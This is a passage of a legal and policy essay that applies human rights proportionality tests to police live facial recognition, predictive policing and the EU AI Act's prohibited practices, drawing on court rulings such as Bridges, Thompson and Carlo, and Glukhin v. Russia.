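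1. A law must authorise the interference, and people must be able to find and understand it. General Comment 16 requires legislation to specify in detail when officials may interfere with privacy, and General Comment 34 rules out unfettered discretion for those who restrict expression.
2. The interference must serve a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime. Silencing critics is not one.
3. The measure must be suitable, meaning that it actually helps to achieve the aim.
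4. No milder measure would do. General Comment 27 (1999), on freedom of movement, requires the "least intrusive instrument" among those that might work.
5. The gain must justify the harm to people's rights, which British judges call a fair balance.

Under the Siracusa Principles, the state bears the burden of justifying a limitation on rights. This matters for AI because the police and their supplier usually hold the error rates, the watchlists and the contract, and a person who has walked past a camera has none of this information.

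Most court rulings on police facial recognition apply the European Convention on Human Rights, the Council of Europe's main treaty, rather than the ICCPR. Article 8 of the Convention protects private life, and Articles 10 and 11 protect expression and assembly. The Convention's tests are similar enough to the ICCPR's for the rulings to be useful outside Europe, although they are not binding there.

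### Who is on the watchlist, and where the cameras go

Live facial recognition compares the faces in a video feed with a watchlist of photographs. The software turns each face into a set of measurements and scores its similarity to every face on the list. If a score passes a threshold, the system alerts an officer, who looks at the two pictures and decides whether to stop the person. The police can usually adjust the threshold, but the system raises many false alarms if they set it too low and misses people they want if they set it too high.

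The leading British case is the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). South Wales Police had used live facial recognition about 50 times between 2017 and 2019 and may have scanned 500,000 faces. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had been near the cameras twice, on a Cardiff shopping street and outside a defence exhibition. He was not on a watchlist, and the system would have deleted the scans of his face almost at once.

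A lower court had rejected Bridges's claim entirely. The Court of Appeal disagreed because the police failed the first step. Data protection law, a national code of practice and the force's own policies all applied to the cameras, but none made clear who could go on a watchlist or where the police could use the cameras. The lists had included people of "possible interest" for intelligence purposes, which could be almost anybody. The police policy described the kinds of event where officers had tried the system but set no criteria for choosing locations. The judges accepted that a more intrusive measure needs a more precise law, and considered facial recognition much more intrusive than ordinary photography.

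The Court of Appeal also held that the force had breached its equality duty under British law by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, even though there was no clear evidence that it was.

The police could still use the cameras again under a better policy, and London's Metropolitan Police later wrote one. The High Court considered that policy in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026). Officers had stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, near London Bridge in February 2024 after the system wrongly matched him to his brother, who was on a watchlist. They threatened to arrest Thompson when he declined to give his fingerprints. The other claimant, Silkie Carlo, runs the campaign group Big Brother Watch.

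The September 2024 policy allows the cameras at crime hotspots and places where missing people are likely to be, in operations to protect events or important sites, and where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will appear. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) describes how the police identify hotspots using a grid of hexagons laid over London. They score each hexagon on three years of crime data, and those in the top quarter for their local command area qualify as hotspots. Officers may also draw on "operational experience", which the claimants thought too subjective. The judges took the phrase to mean the force's collective knowledge, not one officer's hunch, and dismissed the claim in April 2026.

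The claimants argued that the rules on location could justify cameras in more than half of London, according to Panopticon's *AI and Policing*, a legal blog article that names the barristers who acted for the police. The court answered that a broad power can still be lawful if rules prevent officers from using it arbitrarily. Administrative Court Blog's *In Accordance With Law* (2026) argues, mainly from earlier cases, that the judges were wrong on this point. Page reported in May that Thompson intended to appeal.

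The result shows that the first step is a limited basis for a ban. Police forces have failed this test more clearly than the others, but they can pass it by writing better rules, without scanning fewer people. Thompson and Carlo did not challenge the proportionality of the policy, and the court refused to admit expert reports on the cameras' reach and effectiveness because they were not relevant to the legal issues before it. Page adds that the judges declined to speculate about permanent cameras.

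### Fifty thousand faces

Police forces can usually meet the second step, which requires a legitimate aim. Finding wanted or missing people is a legitimate aim, and Bridges did not dispute it. Whether the cameras are suitable for that aim depends on how many wanted people they find and how often the cameras are wrong.

Suppose that 50,000 people cross the square in a day and 10 of them are wanted. The system catches 9 of the 10, but it also raises a false alert for 1 in every 1,000 of the other 49,990, or about 50 people. Only 9 of the roughly 59 alerts, or about 15%, are correct, so most of the people officers stop because of an alert have done nothing. Wanted people are so rare in the crowd that even a small error rate among everyone else produces far more false alerts than correct ones.

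If the software improved a hundredfold, to 1 false alert per 100,000 faces, it would raise one false alert every two days on average, and about 95% of its alerts would be right.

| False alerts per face scanned | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right | Uninvolved people scanned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | about 50 | about 15% | 49,990 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | about 0.5 | about 95% | 49,990 |
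| 3 in 1,000,000 | 9 | about 0.15 | about 98% | 49,990 |

All three rates are close to real ones or better. South Wales Police set a ceiling of 1 in 1,000 in its procedures at the time of the Bridges case, though it did better on the shopping street, where 8 of 10 possible matches were right. The Metropolitan Police gave the rate of 3 in 1 million for the year to September 2025, after scanning more than 3 million faces, according to BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. That makes about ten false alerts. Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests over the same period, more than a quarter of which involved violence against women and girls.

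Newer figures are similar. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, more than 470,000 people passed cameras on lampposts and other street fixtures, and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The OECD's *London Police's AI Facial Recognition Leads to 173 Arrests, Sparks Privacy Concerns* (2026) reports one known misidentification. On these figures, the argument that live facial recognition mostly stops the wrong people is out of date, at least in London.

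The remaining errors may still affect some groups more than others. The BBC reported that eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts concerned Black people. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Ten cases is a small sample, but it still provides some evidence. If 40% of the people who walked past had been Black, and everyone had run the same risk, the chance of eight or more of the ten being Black would have been only about 1 in 80. The software need not be the cause, since a watchlist with many Black suspects creates more chances of confusing Black passers-by with someone on the list. But under the Siracusa Principles the police would have to explain the figure, and the small sample size doesn't explain it.

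The last column of the table stays the same however accurate the software becomes, because the police still scan 49,990 people who have nothing to do with their inquiries, or about 5,500 for each wanted person they find. The Metropolitan Police scanned over 3.5 million faces in 2025 and made 1,010 arrests, according to South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition*, which comes to about 3,500 faces per arrest. In Croydon the figure was about 2,700.

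An accurate system can also be useless. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that London's rail police spent £320,000 on a trial that scanned more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition. A force with only this result as evidence would struggle to pass the third step, and the fifth would be harder still. The Croydon pilot passes the third step comfortably. The same technology can therefore be suitable in one place and not in another, which is a reason to test particular uses and makes it difficult to reach a single verdict on all of them.

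### Whether a milder measure would do

Police looking for ten named people have other methods. They can visit the suspects' homes, watch places where the suspects are known to go, or search footage recorded near the scene of a crime. They can also limit their use of live cameras to a shorter watchlist, to an hour at a time, or to suspects in violent crimes.

Arrest totals cannot show whether these alternatives would be enough, because some of the 173 people arrested in Croydon would probably have been found without the cameras. To estimate how many would not have been, a police force could compare similar districts with and without cameras, using the same amount of officers' time in each. Without some such comparison, a judge has to rely on the force's own claim that the cameras are necessary.

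The Human Rights Committee calls for the least intrusive instrument among those that might work. British courts ask whether a less intrusive measure was available "without unacceptably compromising the objective", which gives the police more room to argue that knocking on doors is too slow. This step has hardly figured in the British appeals. Bridges's barrister made no submissions on it to the Court of Appeal, and Thompson and Carlo did not raise proportionality at all. The argument that a less intrusive measure was available is probably the most neglected argument for a ban.

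### Weighing many small intrusions

The Court of Appeal considered the fifth step in Bridges and found for the police on it, although it did not need to because they had already lost on the first. The benefits were potentially great, since the cameras had led to two arrests on the shopping street and, at the exhibition, had picked out someone who had made a bomb threat there the year before. The effect on Bridges himself was slight, because no officer saw the data and the system kept none of it.

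Bridges's barrister argued that the judges should count everyone who had walked past the cameras. The court replied that the impact on each of the others was equally negligible, and that weighing it was "not a question of simple multiplication". This is the weakest part of the judgment, because negligible impacts can add up to a large one, just as a tax of one pound raises millions if millions of people pay it. Some of the harm is also collective, and a court that examines one person's scan will miss it. According to Page, Carlo has stayed away from protests and public events where the police use the cameras. If enough people do the same, the demonstration is smaller for everyone who still attends.

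Bachelet took this wider view in her 2020 report on protests, which described facial recognition at assemblies as an interference on a "mass and indiscriminate scale", because the system must process every face in range. The European Court of Human Rights later quoted this passage.

The Court of Appeal accepted that a court might count the effect on everyone if someone challenged a general measure, such as a policy or a statute, but Bridges had complained about two particular days. The European Court had already judged a general power this way in *S. and Marper v United Kingdom* (2008), where it condemned the "blanket and indiscriminate" retention of fingerprints and DNA from people who had not been convicted. A lawyer who wants to stop permanent cameras in the square would therefore do better to challenge the whole policy than the scan of a single client. Thompson and Carlo challenged a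 policy, but only for being unclear, so neither British ruling decides whether scanning millions of Londoners a year is proportionate. Big Brother Watch (2025) thinks it is not, and said it makes London feel like an "open prison".

The balance looks different when police use facial recognition against a protester, as the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) shows. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of a prosecuted activist. Police found pictures of his protest on Telegram, identified him within two days and arrested him on the underground the following week. A court fined him about €283 for failing to give notice of a one-man demonstration.

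The Russian government never openly admitted to using facial recognition on Glukhin. Russian law did not require the police to record its use, which made his claim hard to prove. The European Court inferred that the police had used it from how quickly they identified him, from other reported cases, and from the government's reliance on a decree about facial recognition cameras. The inference was generous to Glukhin, but any other approach would let the police benefit from keeping no records.

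The judges had "strong doubts" that Russian law met the legality test, because it seemed to permit the use of biometric data in any judicial proceedings, however trivial. They assumed that the police had a legitimate aim and decided the case on necessity. They wrote that live facial recognition needs the highest level of justification. The offence was minor, the demonstration had been peaceful and had put nobody in danger, and using the technology could discourage other people from protesting. The court unanimously found violations of the rights to privacy and freedom of expression.

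*The Data Brief*, a commentary from the barristers' chambers 5 Essex Chambers, discusses how this fits with British law. The outcomes are compatible, since South Wales Police were looking for people on a list and deleted everybody else's data, while the Moscow police tracked down a man for holding up a cardboard figure. The reasoning is harder to reconcile, because it is odd to demand the highest level of justification for a technology whose effect on nearly everyone is negligible. Applying the strict standard only to the person whom the police pick out could resolve this, but it would leave the 49,990 people in the square with almost no claim, and the European Court did not go that far.

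In *Glukhin v. Russia*, the European Court of Human Rights expressly declined to decide whether facial recognition is justified in general and considered only what had happened to Glukhin. Cocito (2024) therefore reads the judgment as calling facial recognition highly intrusive but not inconsistent with fundamental rights. The British judgments did not condemn the technology either. Bridges won because the legal framework was poor, and Thompson and Carlo accepted that police may use the cameras in principle.

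In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky also ruled on how police used the technology. Police had jailed a man for cheque fraud after a face match, although he had not been at the bank. The judge held that the US Constitution forbids an arrest "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The ruling allows the man's lawsuit to go ahead but leaves detectives free to use a match as a lead.

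The courts have partly settled when police may use facial recognition cameras in a public square. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, police may not use them to identify a peaceful demonstrator over a minor breach of the rules. In Britain, police may probably use them to search for suspects for a few hours if a published policy limits the watchlist and the location. The courts have not yet decided whether police may use permanent cameras that scan everyone every day, and the Metropolitan Police plan to put fixed cameras in London's West End by the end of 2026. A ban on live scanning, even one with exceptions like the EU's, goes further than any of these judgments.

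### The objection that judges decide as they please

A sceptic may conclude that a finding of proportionality is only a judge's opinion. The fifth step requires comparing things that have no common unit, such as an arrest for rape and a crowd's anonymity, and reasonable people will differ.

Judges can disagree about whether a measure strikes a fair balance. This was partly the issue in a recent British case that did not involve AI. The High Court quashed the government's ban on Palestine Action, a protest group that ministers had classed as a terrorist organisation. In June 2026 five appeal judges reversed the decision, partly because they thought the High Court had misjudged the balance (Metzer, *Court of Appeal upholds Palestine Action proscription*, 2026). The group's co-founder then obtained permission to appeal to the Supreme Court, so the outcome may change again (The Jewish Chronicle,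 *Palestine Action founder allowed to appeal proscription in Supreme Court*, 2026).

National and international courts can also reach different conclusions about the same case. British police kept records on John Catt, who had been going to peace demonstrations since 1948 and had no convictions from the protests at issue. The UK Supreme Court found this lawful, but in 2019 the European Court of Human Rights found it disproportionate on the same facts and under the same treaty article. International bodies also disagree about how much deference to show governments. The European Court gives them a "margin of appreciation", or room to reach their own view, while the Human Rights Committee rejected this approach for freedom of expression in General Comment 34.

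The objection is strongest against the fifth step and much weaker against the others. Two judges who read a published rule can usually agree on whether it limits a watchlist, though the first court in Bridges shows that they do not always. Whether the cameras led to any arrests is a question of fact. If a police force fails any of the first four steps, the judge does not have to weigh anonymity against arrests. The burden of proof further reduces the judge's discretion, because a judge in doubt should rule against the state.

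An alternative to these tests is a catastrophe threshold, which gives the same answer in every court if people can measure the quantity it is based on. But someone has to choose the number, and California's legislators negotiated theirs. Setting a threshold therefore also involves discretion, though legislators use it once, in advance, while judges use it in each case and have to publish their reasons.

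For an international red line, however, variation between countries is a defect. If the European Court condemns a use of AI and courts elsewhere accept it, a company can go on selling the system there. Courts are sometimes right to reach different answers, because a camera network that is tolerable under independent oversight may be intolerable without it. But a limit that depends on the quality of each country's oversight does not work well as a red line.

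Legislators can weigh the competing interests themselves and write the result into a general rule. Courts sometimes accept such rules even when they catch harmless cases. In *Animal Defenders International v United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights considered a British law that banned all paid political advertising on television and radio. An animal welfare group argued that its own advertisement threatened nobody. The court upheld the law by nine votes to eight, partly because Parliament had examined the alternatives carefully and because case-by-case exceptions risked abuse and uncertainty.

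## Choosing between a ban, a moratorium and conditions of use

A court's finding that one use of AI was unlawful does not settle how strict a general rule should be, because a better policy can make some unlawful uses lawful but not others. South Wales Police lost to Edward Bridges because their policy on facial recognition cameras was vague, and improving it was enough to let them start again. A better policy would not have made it lawful to use the cameras to pick out worshippers on their way to a mosque.

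One way to choose is to ask whether the system would still harm people if it worked perfectly and everyone running it obeyed the rules. If it would, the harm lies in the system's purpose, and the right remedy is a ban. For example, a government that scores its citizens' loyalty and gives the disloyal worse housing does more harm the more accurate its scores are. If the harm comes from errors or missing rules instead, the remedy depends on whether safeguards exist. If they do, legislators can permit the system on condition that its operators use them. If safeguards could be developed but haven't been, a moratorium keeps the system out of use until they are.

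A Brazilian case shows how a condition of use works. ViaQuatro, a company that runs a metro line in São Paulo, used cameras to study passengers' reactions to advertisements, and a court found that this violated their privacy. According to ARTICLE 19's (2024) study of AI red lines around the world, the judgment lets the company resume only if it first obtains passengers' consent. A moratorium would suit a welfare office whose fraud-detection software has never had its error rate measured, because somebody could measure it, but until then nobody knows how many honest claimants the software accuses.

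It can be hard to tell whether a safeguard is merely missing or impossible to provide. Software that reads emotions from faces makes many errors, but ARTICLE 19 rejects the argument for a moratorium until vendors reduce them, because the software relies on a discredited theory that people everywhere show the same feelings with the same expressions. If that is right, no vendor can ever meet the condition for lifting the moratorium, and legislators would do better to pass a ban openly.

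Safeguards can prevent most of the wrongful stops that live face recognition causes in a public square, but the system still scans everyone else there. Someone who worries mainly about wrongful stops will probably want a moratorium, while someone who objects to the scanning itself will want a ban.

### What it takes to lift a moratorium

A moratorium can end on a fixed date or when certain conditions are met. California chose a fixed date when it barred police for three years from using face recognition or other biometric surveillance with officers' body cameras. Legislators did not extend the moratorium, so it ended on 1 January 2023 without the police having to prove anything. Anyone who wanted to keep it had to persuade legislators again.

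If a moratorium lasts until someone meets its conditions, the burden of justification falls on whoever wants to use the system, much as the Siracusa Principles place that burden on the state. ARTICLE 19 would require the same of anyone seeking an exemption from a ban, who would have to prove that the use is lawful, necessary and proportionate, that going without it would harm public safety, and that no less intrusive method would work.

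For the cameras in the square, the UN human rights office's 2021 conditions cover accuracy, discrimination, data protection and oversight. The necessity test also requires evidence that the cameras find people whom ordinary police work would miss. Legislators should write these conditions so that an outsider can check them, for example by setting a maximum rate of false alerts for each ethnic group and saying who will measure it. A condition such as "adequate safeguards" is vague enough that the police could simply declare they had met it. Parliament or an independent regulator should also decide when to lift the moratorium, because the police and the vendor both have an interest in the outcome.

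Police can test the accuracy of live cameras with volunteers, but they can only show what the cameras add to their work by using them on the public somewhere. A moratorium therefore needs an exception for trials, with named places, an end date and outside evaluators. Without these limits, a trial can easily become the deployment that legislators meant to postpone. The Croydon pilot, for example, led to an expansion.

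### Why legislators write flat rules, and what they lose

Case-by-case testing is slow. Bridges first passed the cameras in December 2017 and won his appeal in August 2020. Shaun Thompson waited more than two years for a judgment and lost. Both needed lawyers, and they first had to know that the police had used the technology, which Nikolay Glukhin could only infer. A flat rule spares people this process. The police know in advance what they may not do, and vendors know not to build the product for that market.

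Flat rules also suit software because of the scale at which it operates. Judges can examine search warrants one at a time because the police ask for a limited number of them, but a camera makes too many comparisons in an afternoon for judges to examine each one.

The main drawback of a flat ban is that it also forbids harmless uses. A ban on police use of face recognition, read literally, stops an officer from unlocking a phone with their face and a clerk from using software to find and blur bystanders' faces before the city releases a video. American cities have had to write exemptions for both.

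Legislators are also slow to revise a list of banned practices. An app called DeepNude was turning photographs of clothed women into fake nudes in 2019, two years before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. The Act became law in 2024 without banning such apps, and the EU's ban on them has applied only since 2 December 2026. A court could have acted earlier, but only for a victim who could find someone to sue.

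### Where campaigners have won biometric bans

ARTICLE 19 drew on expert meetings and interviews with civil society groups to advise campaigners who want red lines on AI, especially on biometric technology. It found that very few legislators had enacted such red lines. Most of the examples were city laws in the United States, starting with San Francisco's 2019 ban on city departments using face recognition. Other cities followed, including Oakland, Berkeley, Boston, Minneapolis and Portland, Oregon.

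The cities' bans differ in scope. San Francisco forbade its departments to obtain, keep or use face recognition. Boston also stopped officials from arranging for a third party to run a system on the city's behalf. Portland's ban covers gifts as well as purchases, which is useful because companies sometimes donate systems to public bodies or lend them for a trial. Minneapolis also barred contracts that help a vendor improve its software.

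Some of the exemptions are broad. Brookline, Massachusetts, lets officials use evidence from face recognition when investigating a specific crime. Boston has a similar exemption but adds a clause limiting it to evidence that the city neither produced nor requested, so its police cannot ask a neighbouring force to run the search for them.

Some bans that campaigners had won were later relaxed. In 2022 New Orleans reinstated face recognition as an investigative tool, citing rising violence, and Virginia replaced a near-total ban on local police use with a list of permitted uses. Italy's parliament imposed a moratorium on face-recognition cameras in public places in 2021, but it exempted judges and prosecutors and let the police seek case-by-case approval from the data protection authority.

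ARTICLE 19 advises campaigners to demand transparency, especially about procurement, because a government that has already paid for a system is reluctant to give it up. It also advises them to build a broad coalition around a clear account of the harm, consider whether a public campaign might provoke a permissive law, choose the type and scope of the red line deliberately, and press for the red line to cover exports.

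The group does not insist on a ban in every case. A moratorium can allow time for debate where a government would refuse to discuss a ban. The group also warns against relying on the argument that face recognition is inaccurate, since vendors will improve it, and the London figures show that they have. An argument based only on errors supports a moratorium at most, and it gets weaker every year.

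It also warned that a lawsuit can backfire if the court decides the existing rules are good enough, as Thompson and Silkie Carlo have since found in London.

Some of the study's other examples have since changed. It noted that companies can quickly undo voluntary commitments, such as Google's promise not to build surveillance that violates international norms. Google dropped that promise in February 2025. Later that year, journalists revealed that New Orleans police had been receiving automatic alerts from face-recognition cameras run by a private non-profit, although the city's 2022 rules allowed only searches for particular suspects. A third-party clause like Boston's would have directly addressed that arrangement.

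### What Article 5 of the EU AI Act forbids

The largest change since the study is that the EU's prohibitions now apply. The Commission had originally proposed four, covering manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, some social scoring and some live biometric identification by police. Civil society groups such as EDRi and Access Now took part in the debate, and the final Act contained more prohibitions than the proposal, as *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) recounts. Eight took effect on 2 February 2025, and the EU has since added two. In simplified form, Article 5 forbids:

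- manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm;
- exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation in a similar way;
- social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment;
- predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits;
- building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or CCTV;
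- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- sorting individuals by biometric data to infer their race, politics, religion or sexual orientation, among other things;
- live ("real-time") biometric identification by police in public spaces, with exceptions;
- generating realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent;
- generating child sexual abuse material.

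Small differences in wording can greatly change what a ban covers. Most of these prohibitions cover selling a system as well as using it. The one on live identification covers only use, as the text quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* shows, so a European company may still make and sell the software. Article 5 also doesn't prohibit police from running face recognition on recorded footage, which the Act treats as high-risk and subject to conditions.

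The European Commission has published guidelines on how it interprets the list, but they are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on its meaning.

### How the exceptions for police repeat the necessity test

Police may use live identification only when it is "strictly necessary" for one of three purposes. The first is to search for missing people and for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. The second is to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. The third is to look for suspects in certain serious crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

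Even then, Article 5 makes the police go through the same tests that a human rights court would apply.

| Human rights test | How it returns in the exception |
|---|---|
| A clear law authorises the measure | The country must first pass its own law permitting such use |
| The aim is legitimate | The police must pursue one of the listed purposes |
| The measure is suitable | A judge or independent authority must see objective evidence or clear indications that the use is necessary for that purpose |
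| No milder measure would do | The use must be strictly necessary, with limits on time, place and the people sought |
| The gain justifies the harm | The police must assess the effect on fundamental rights and weigh it against the harm of not using the system |

The authorisation must normally come in advance. In an urgent case the police may start first if they request authorisation within 24 hours, as *Prohibited AI Practices* explains. If the judge refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results. Nor may they take a decision that harms someone legally on the strength of a match alone, according to the Act's 35th recital, which DATUREX, a German data protection firm, reproduces. (Recitals are the numbered reasons at the start of an EU law.)

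Suppose the police in the square want to find ten people, three wanted for murder and seven for shoplifting. A judge could authorise the cameras for an afternoon to find the three murder suspects. The police could not also use them to search for the other seven, or to identify a demonstrator who had failed to give notice of a protest. A permanent network like the one planned for London's West End would be hard to fit within these limits.

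The other exceptions in Article 5 include fewer parts of the test. Employers who infer emotions for safety reasons have a legitimate aim, but Article 5 itself does not require them to show that no less intrusive measure would work. The ban on biometric categorisation exempts some categorising of biometric data by law enforcement without mentioning necessity. General data protection and human rights law still applies in both cases, but a victim has to invoke it separately.

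### The objection that exceptions legalise surveillance

Civil society groups had wanted much more, and for a while they seemed likely to get it. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban all live biometric identification in public, as well as emotion recognition by police and border authorities. Neither ban survived negotiations with national governments. ARTICLE 19 says the final text has significant loopholes and quotes the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, as saying that exemptions "can swallow any rule".

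There are two objections to allowing narrow exceptions to a ban. First, police cannot look for one missing child in a crowd without scanning everyone else in it, so even a narrow exception requires mass scanning. Second, a law that describes when police may use a technology can encourage them to buy it. Once they have installed cameras and trained staff for the exceptional case, they have a working system and can seek further uses for it.

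In the recitals, published by DATUREX, the legislators conceded that biometric errors can lead to discrimination and that live use leaves little opportunity for checks or corrections. They argued that some public interests outweigh these risks in a few narrowly defined situations. They chose the crimes by considering which of the 32 offences in the EU's arrest warrant rules were likely to matter more in practice, according to the recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The final list has 16 offences. The Act gives police no new power by itself, because each country must first pass its own law and may choose a stricter one or none.

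This reply answers the charge of legalisation fairly well. Where police already used live face recognition under vague rules, the Act tightened those rules. Where they did not, it changed nothing directly, though it gave ministers a respectable model for a law permitting the practice. But the legislators have no real answer about the missing child. Requiring a judge's permission limits how often the police scan a crowd, but it doesn't protect the people in the crowd when a scan takes place. The legislators decided that finding the child justified scanning them. That judgment is defensible, but it means that Article 5 regulates live face recognition more than it bans it.

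The exclusion for national security is more serious. Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed other parts of Article 2 but not this one. A police force that relies on an exception has to persuade a judge, while an intelligence service covered by the exclusion does not have to justify itself under the Act, even for social scoring. The service is still bound by the ICCPR and the European Convention on Human Rights, but a citizen who challenges it has to rely on the case-by-case test that the ban was supposed to replace.

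The national security exemption covers only systems used exclusively for that purpose, so the Act applies if the police borrow a security service's cameras to catch burglars. In 2020, in a case where a government had made telecoms companies hand over data, the EU's Court of Justice also held that a government cannot escape EU law simply by invoking national security. The judges would probably be less willing to interfere with an agency that ran its own system.

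The prohibitions also apply unevenly within the EU. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices* that the prohibitions aimed at police rest on the EU's data protection powers, while the others rest on its power to regulate the internal market. Ireland and Denmark have treaty opt-outs on police cooperation, and the AI Act's recitals exempt them from the police prohibitions as far as those opt-outs apply.

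### The ban on nudification apps

The newest prohibition, which covers "nudification" apps, is probably the best drafted because it combines a ban with conditions. These apps turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a realistic nude. The European Union's amending regulation forbids companies to put on the market any AI system whose purpose is to make such images without consent, whatever its safeguards. It also forbids them to put a system with lawful uses on the market if it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get it to make the images without significant technical modification. A general image generator therefore stays legal if its maker takes proper precautions, such as filtering requests and responding to reports of misuse. The same structure applies to child sexual abuse material, but with no exception for consent.

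The ban restricts expression and business, so the legislators had to justify it under the tests for qualified rights, which they did in the recitals. The ban on intimate images covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, which excludes cartoons and most artistic nudes. It does not stop developers from building capable image models, and it does not cover edits that leave an existing intimate picture no more explicit, such as changing the background. Testers may check whether a system produces child sexual abuse material if national law gives them a defence, without which the test itself could be a crime.

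The ban on use applies only to people who set out to make the prohibited material. It also does not cover personal, non-professional activity, which the Act excludes from its definition of a "deployer". A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate for private amusement is probably outside the prohibition, and national criminal law has to deal with that case.

The EU ban on AI nudification apps applies to suppliers before a victim has to complain, which was its purpose. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said in *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* that removing content after the harm is done was "not nearly enough". On the day the ban began to apply, the Commission used a separate law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep the apps off their services. The Commission is taking comments on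 draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

A day later, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too soon to judge the ban fairly, but its wording may never cover some people. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They connected 50 members with deepfake pornography, 46 of them women. Manipulated images of eight members were live. Another 22 members appeared on "gateway" pages, which place a link to a nudification app beside a politician's biography or portrait.

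A gateway page is not an AI system, so its owner can argue that the ban does not apply. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover such pages, as well as the misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Covering gateway pages would close a gap, but legislators would have to avoid banning news articles that link to an app in order to criticise it. Open-weight models are harder to regulate. The regulation takes account of how a developer releases a model, but the developer cannot correct copies that others have already downloaded.

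### What makes a red line enforceable

In December 2025, 76 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society met in London to discuss unacceptable AI risks at a closed session of the Athens Roundtable, an annual meeting on AI and the law. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* sets out the ideas that drew notable support, though not necessarily full agreement. Many participants thought that red lines would remain symbolic without technical means of verifying compliance. There was strong consensus that evaluation by people independent of the industry should be mandatory before a model is released.

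The group also discussed a licensing scheme. Governments would decide how much risk is acceptable, licensed certifiers would test models against that standard, and a company whose model failed could lose its licence to operate. Product safety certifiers already work in a similar way. But certifiers that depend on AI companies for business would have a reason to be lenient, so governments would have to check them too.

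Testing works better for enforcing some prohibitions than others. An evaluator can test whether an image generator will turn a photograph of a consenting volunteer into a nude image, but no laboratory test can show whether a police officer will use a lawful camera system to follow an opposition politician. Enforcing a ban on that use depends on records, inspections and people's ability to challenge decisions.

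Experts at the Athens Roundtable proposed red lines against AI surveillance of people for their political beliefs or lawful expression, and against letting AI decide criminal sentences. They wanted people to be able to contest any AI-driven decision that materially affects their lives, but noted that companies often cite trade secrets to avoid explaining their systems. In the discussion of weapons, participants warned that it is hard to verify whether a human overseer is making the decision or just approving the machine's recommendation, and the same is true when police use AI.

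Participants also worried about bans that are too broad. A general prohibition on AI for children, for example, could cut them off from information. Most participants preferred to build red lines into procurement rules, sector laws and model legislation before attempting a treaty.

### Three drafts of a ban on predictive policing

Predictive policing covers several practices, from forecasting burglaries on a map to scoring named people as future criminals. A legislator who has read about an innocent man on a police list might begin with this:

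> No public authority may use artificial intelligence to predict crime.

A ban on all predictive policing would be clear, but far too broad. It would stop a police force from estimating how many officers it needs on New Year's Eve. It would also prohibit the software that Spanish police have used since 2007 to estimate the danger to women who report violent partners. Mistakes by such tools can be fatal, so their use needs strict conditions. But the state has a positive obligation to protect these women, and a ban might make that harder.

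After the police object, the legislator might produce a second draft:

> No police force may arrest a person solely because an AI system has predicted, without human review, that the person will commit an offence.

A ban on arrests based solely on an automated prediction forbids almost nothing. The police can avoid it by having an officer click "approve", or by adding one old arrest record to the prediction. They can also stop, search and follow people freely, provided they don't arrest them. Article 5 of the EU AI Act is better because it bans the prediction itself and not just the arrest, but it also uses the word "solely". Digital Policy Alert fairly describes it as covering "some cases" of predictive policing.

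A workable draft has to be longer:

> No public authority, and no one acting for it, may use or obtain an automated estimate of how likely an identifiable person is to commit, or to have committed, an offence in deciding whether to stop, search, watch or arrest that person. Review by an official does not make such use lawful. This prohibition does not apply if officers already reasonably suspect the person of a specific offence, because of verifiable facts about that person's conduct, and use the system only to analyse evidence of that offence. An authority that relies on this exception must prove that it applies and keep records that allow a court to check. The government must publish a review of this prohibition every three years, but the prohibition remains in force unless parliament repeals it.

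"Obtain" covers a police force that buys scores from a contractor or accepts them as a gift, the problem that Portland and Boston tried to solve. Because the draft lists the decisions it affects, police can still use a risk score to decide whether a threatened woman needs an emergency phone, but not to arrest her partner, which requires evidence of what he has done. Intelligence services are public authorities, so the draft covers them unless parliament deliberately exempts them. The review should make the rule easier to update, but unlike the expiry date in California's moratorium, it cannot end the prohibition by default.

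The draft leaves out forecasts about places, including London's map of crime hotspots. A forecast that singles out one house identifies people, so paragraph 1 should apply to it. For larger areas, a moratorium is probably more suitable than a ban. These forecasts may only send officers back to the streets where they made most of their earlier arrests, but a police force could test for that by comparing its predictions with crimes that residents reported.

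## Applying the UN Guiding Principles to AI companies

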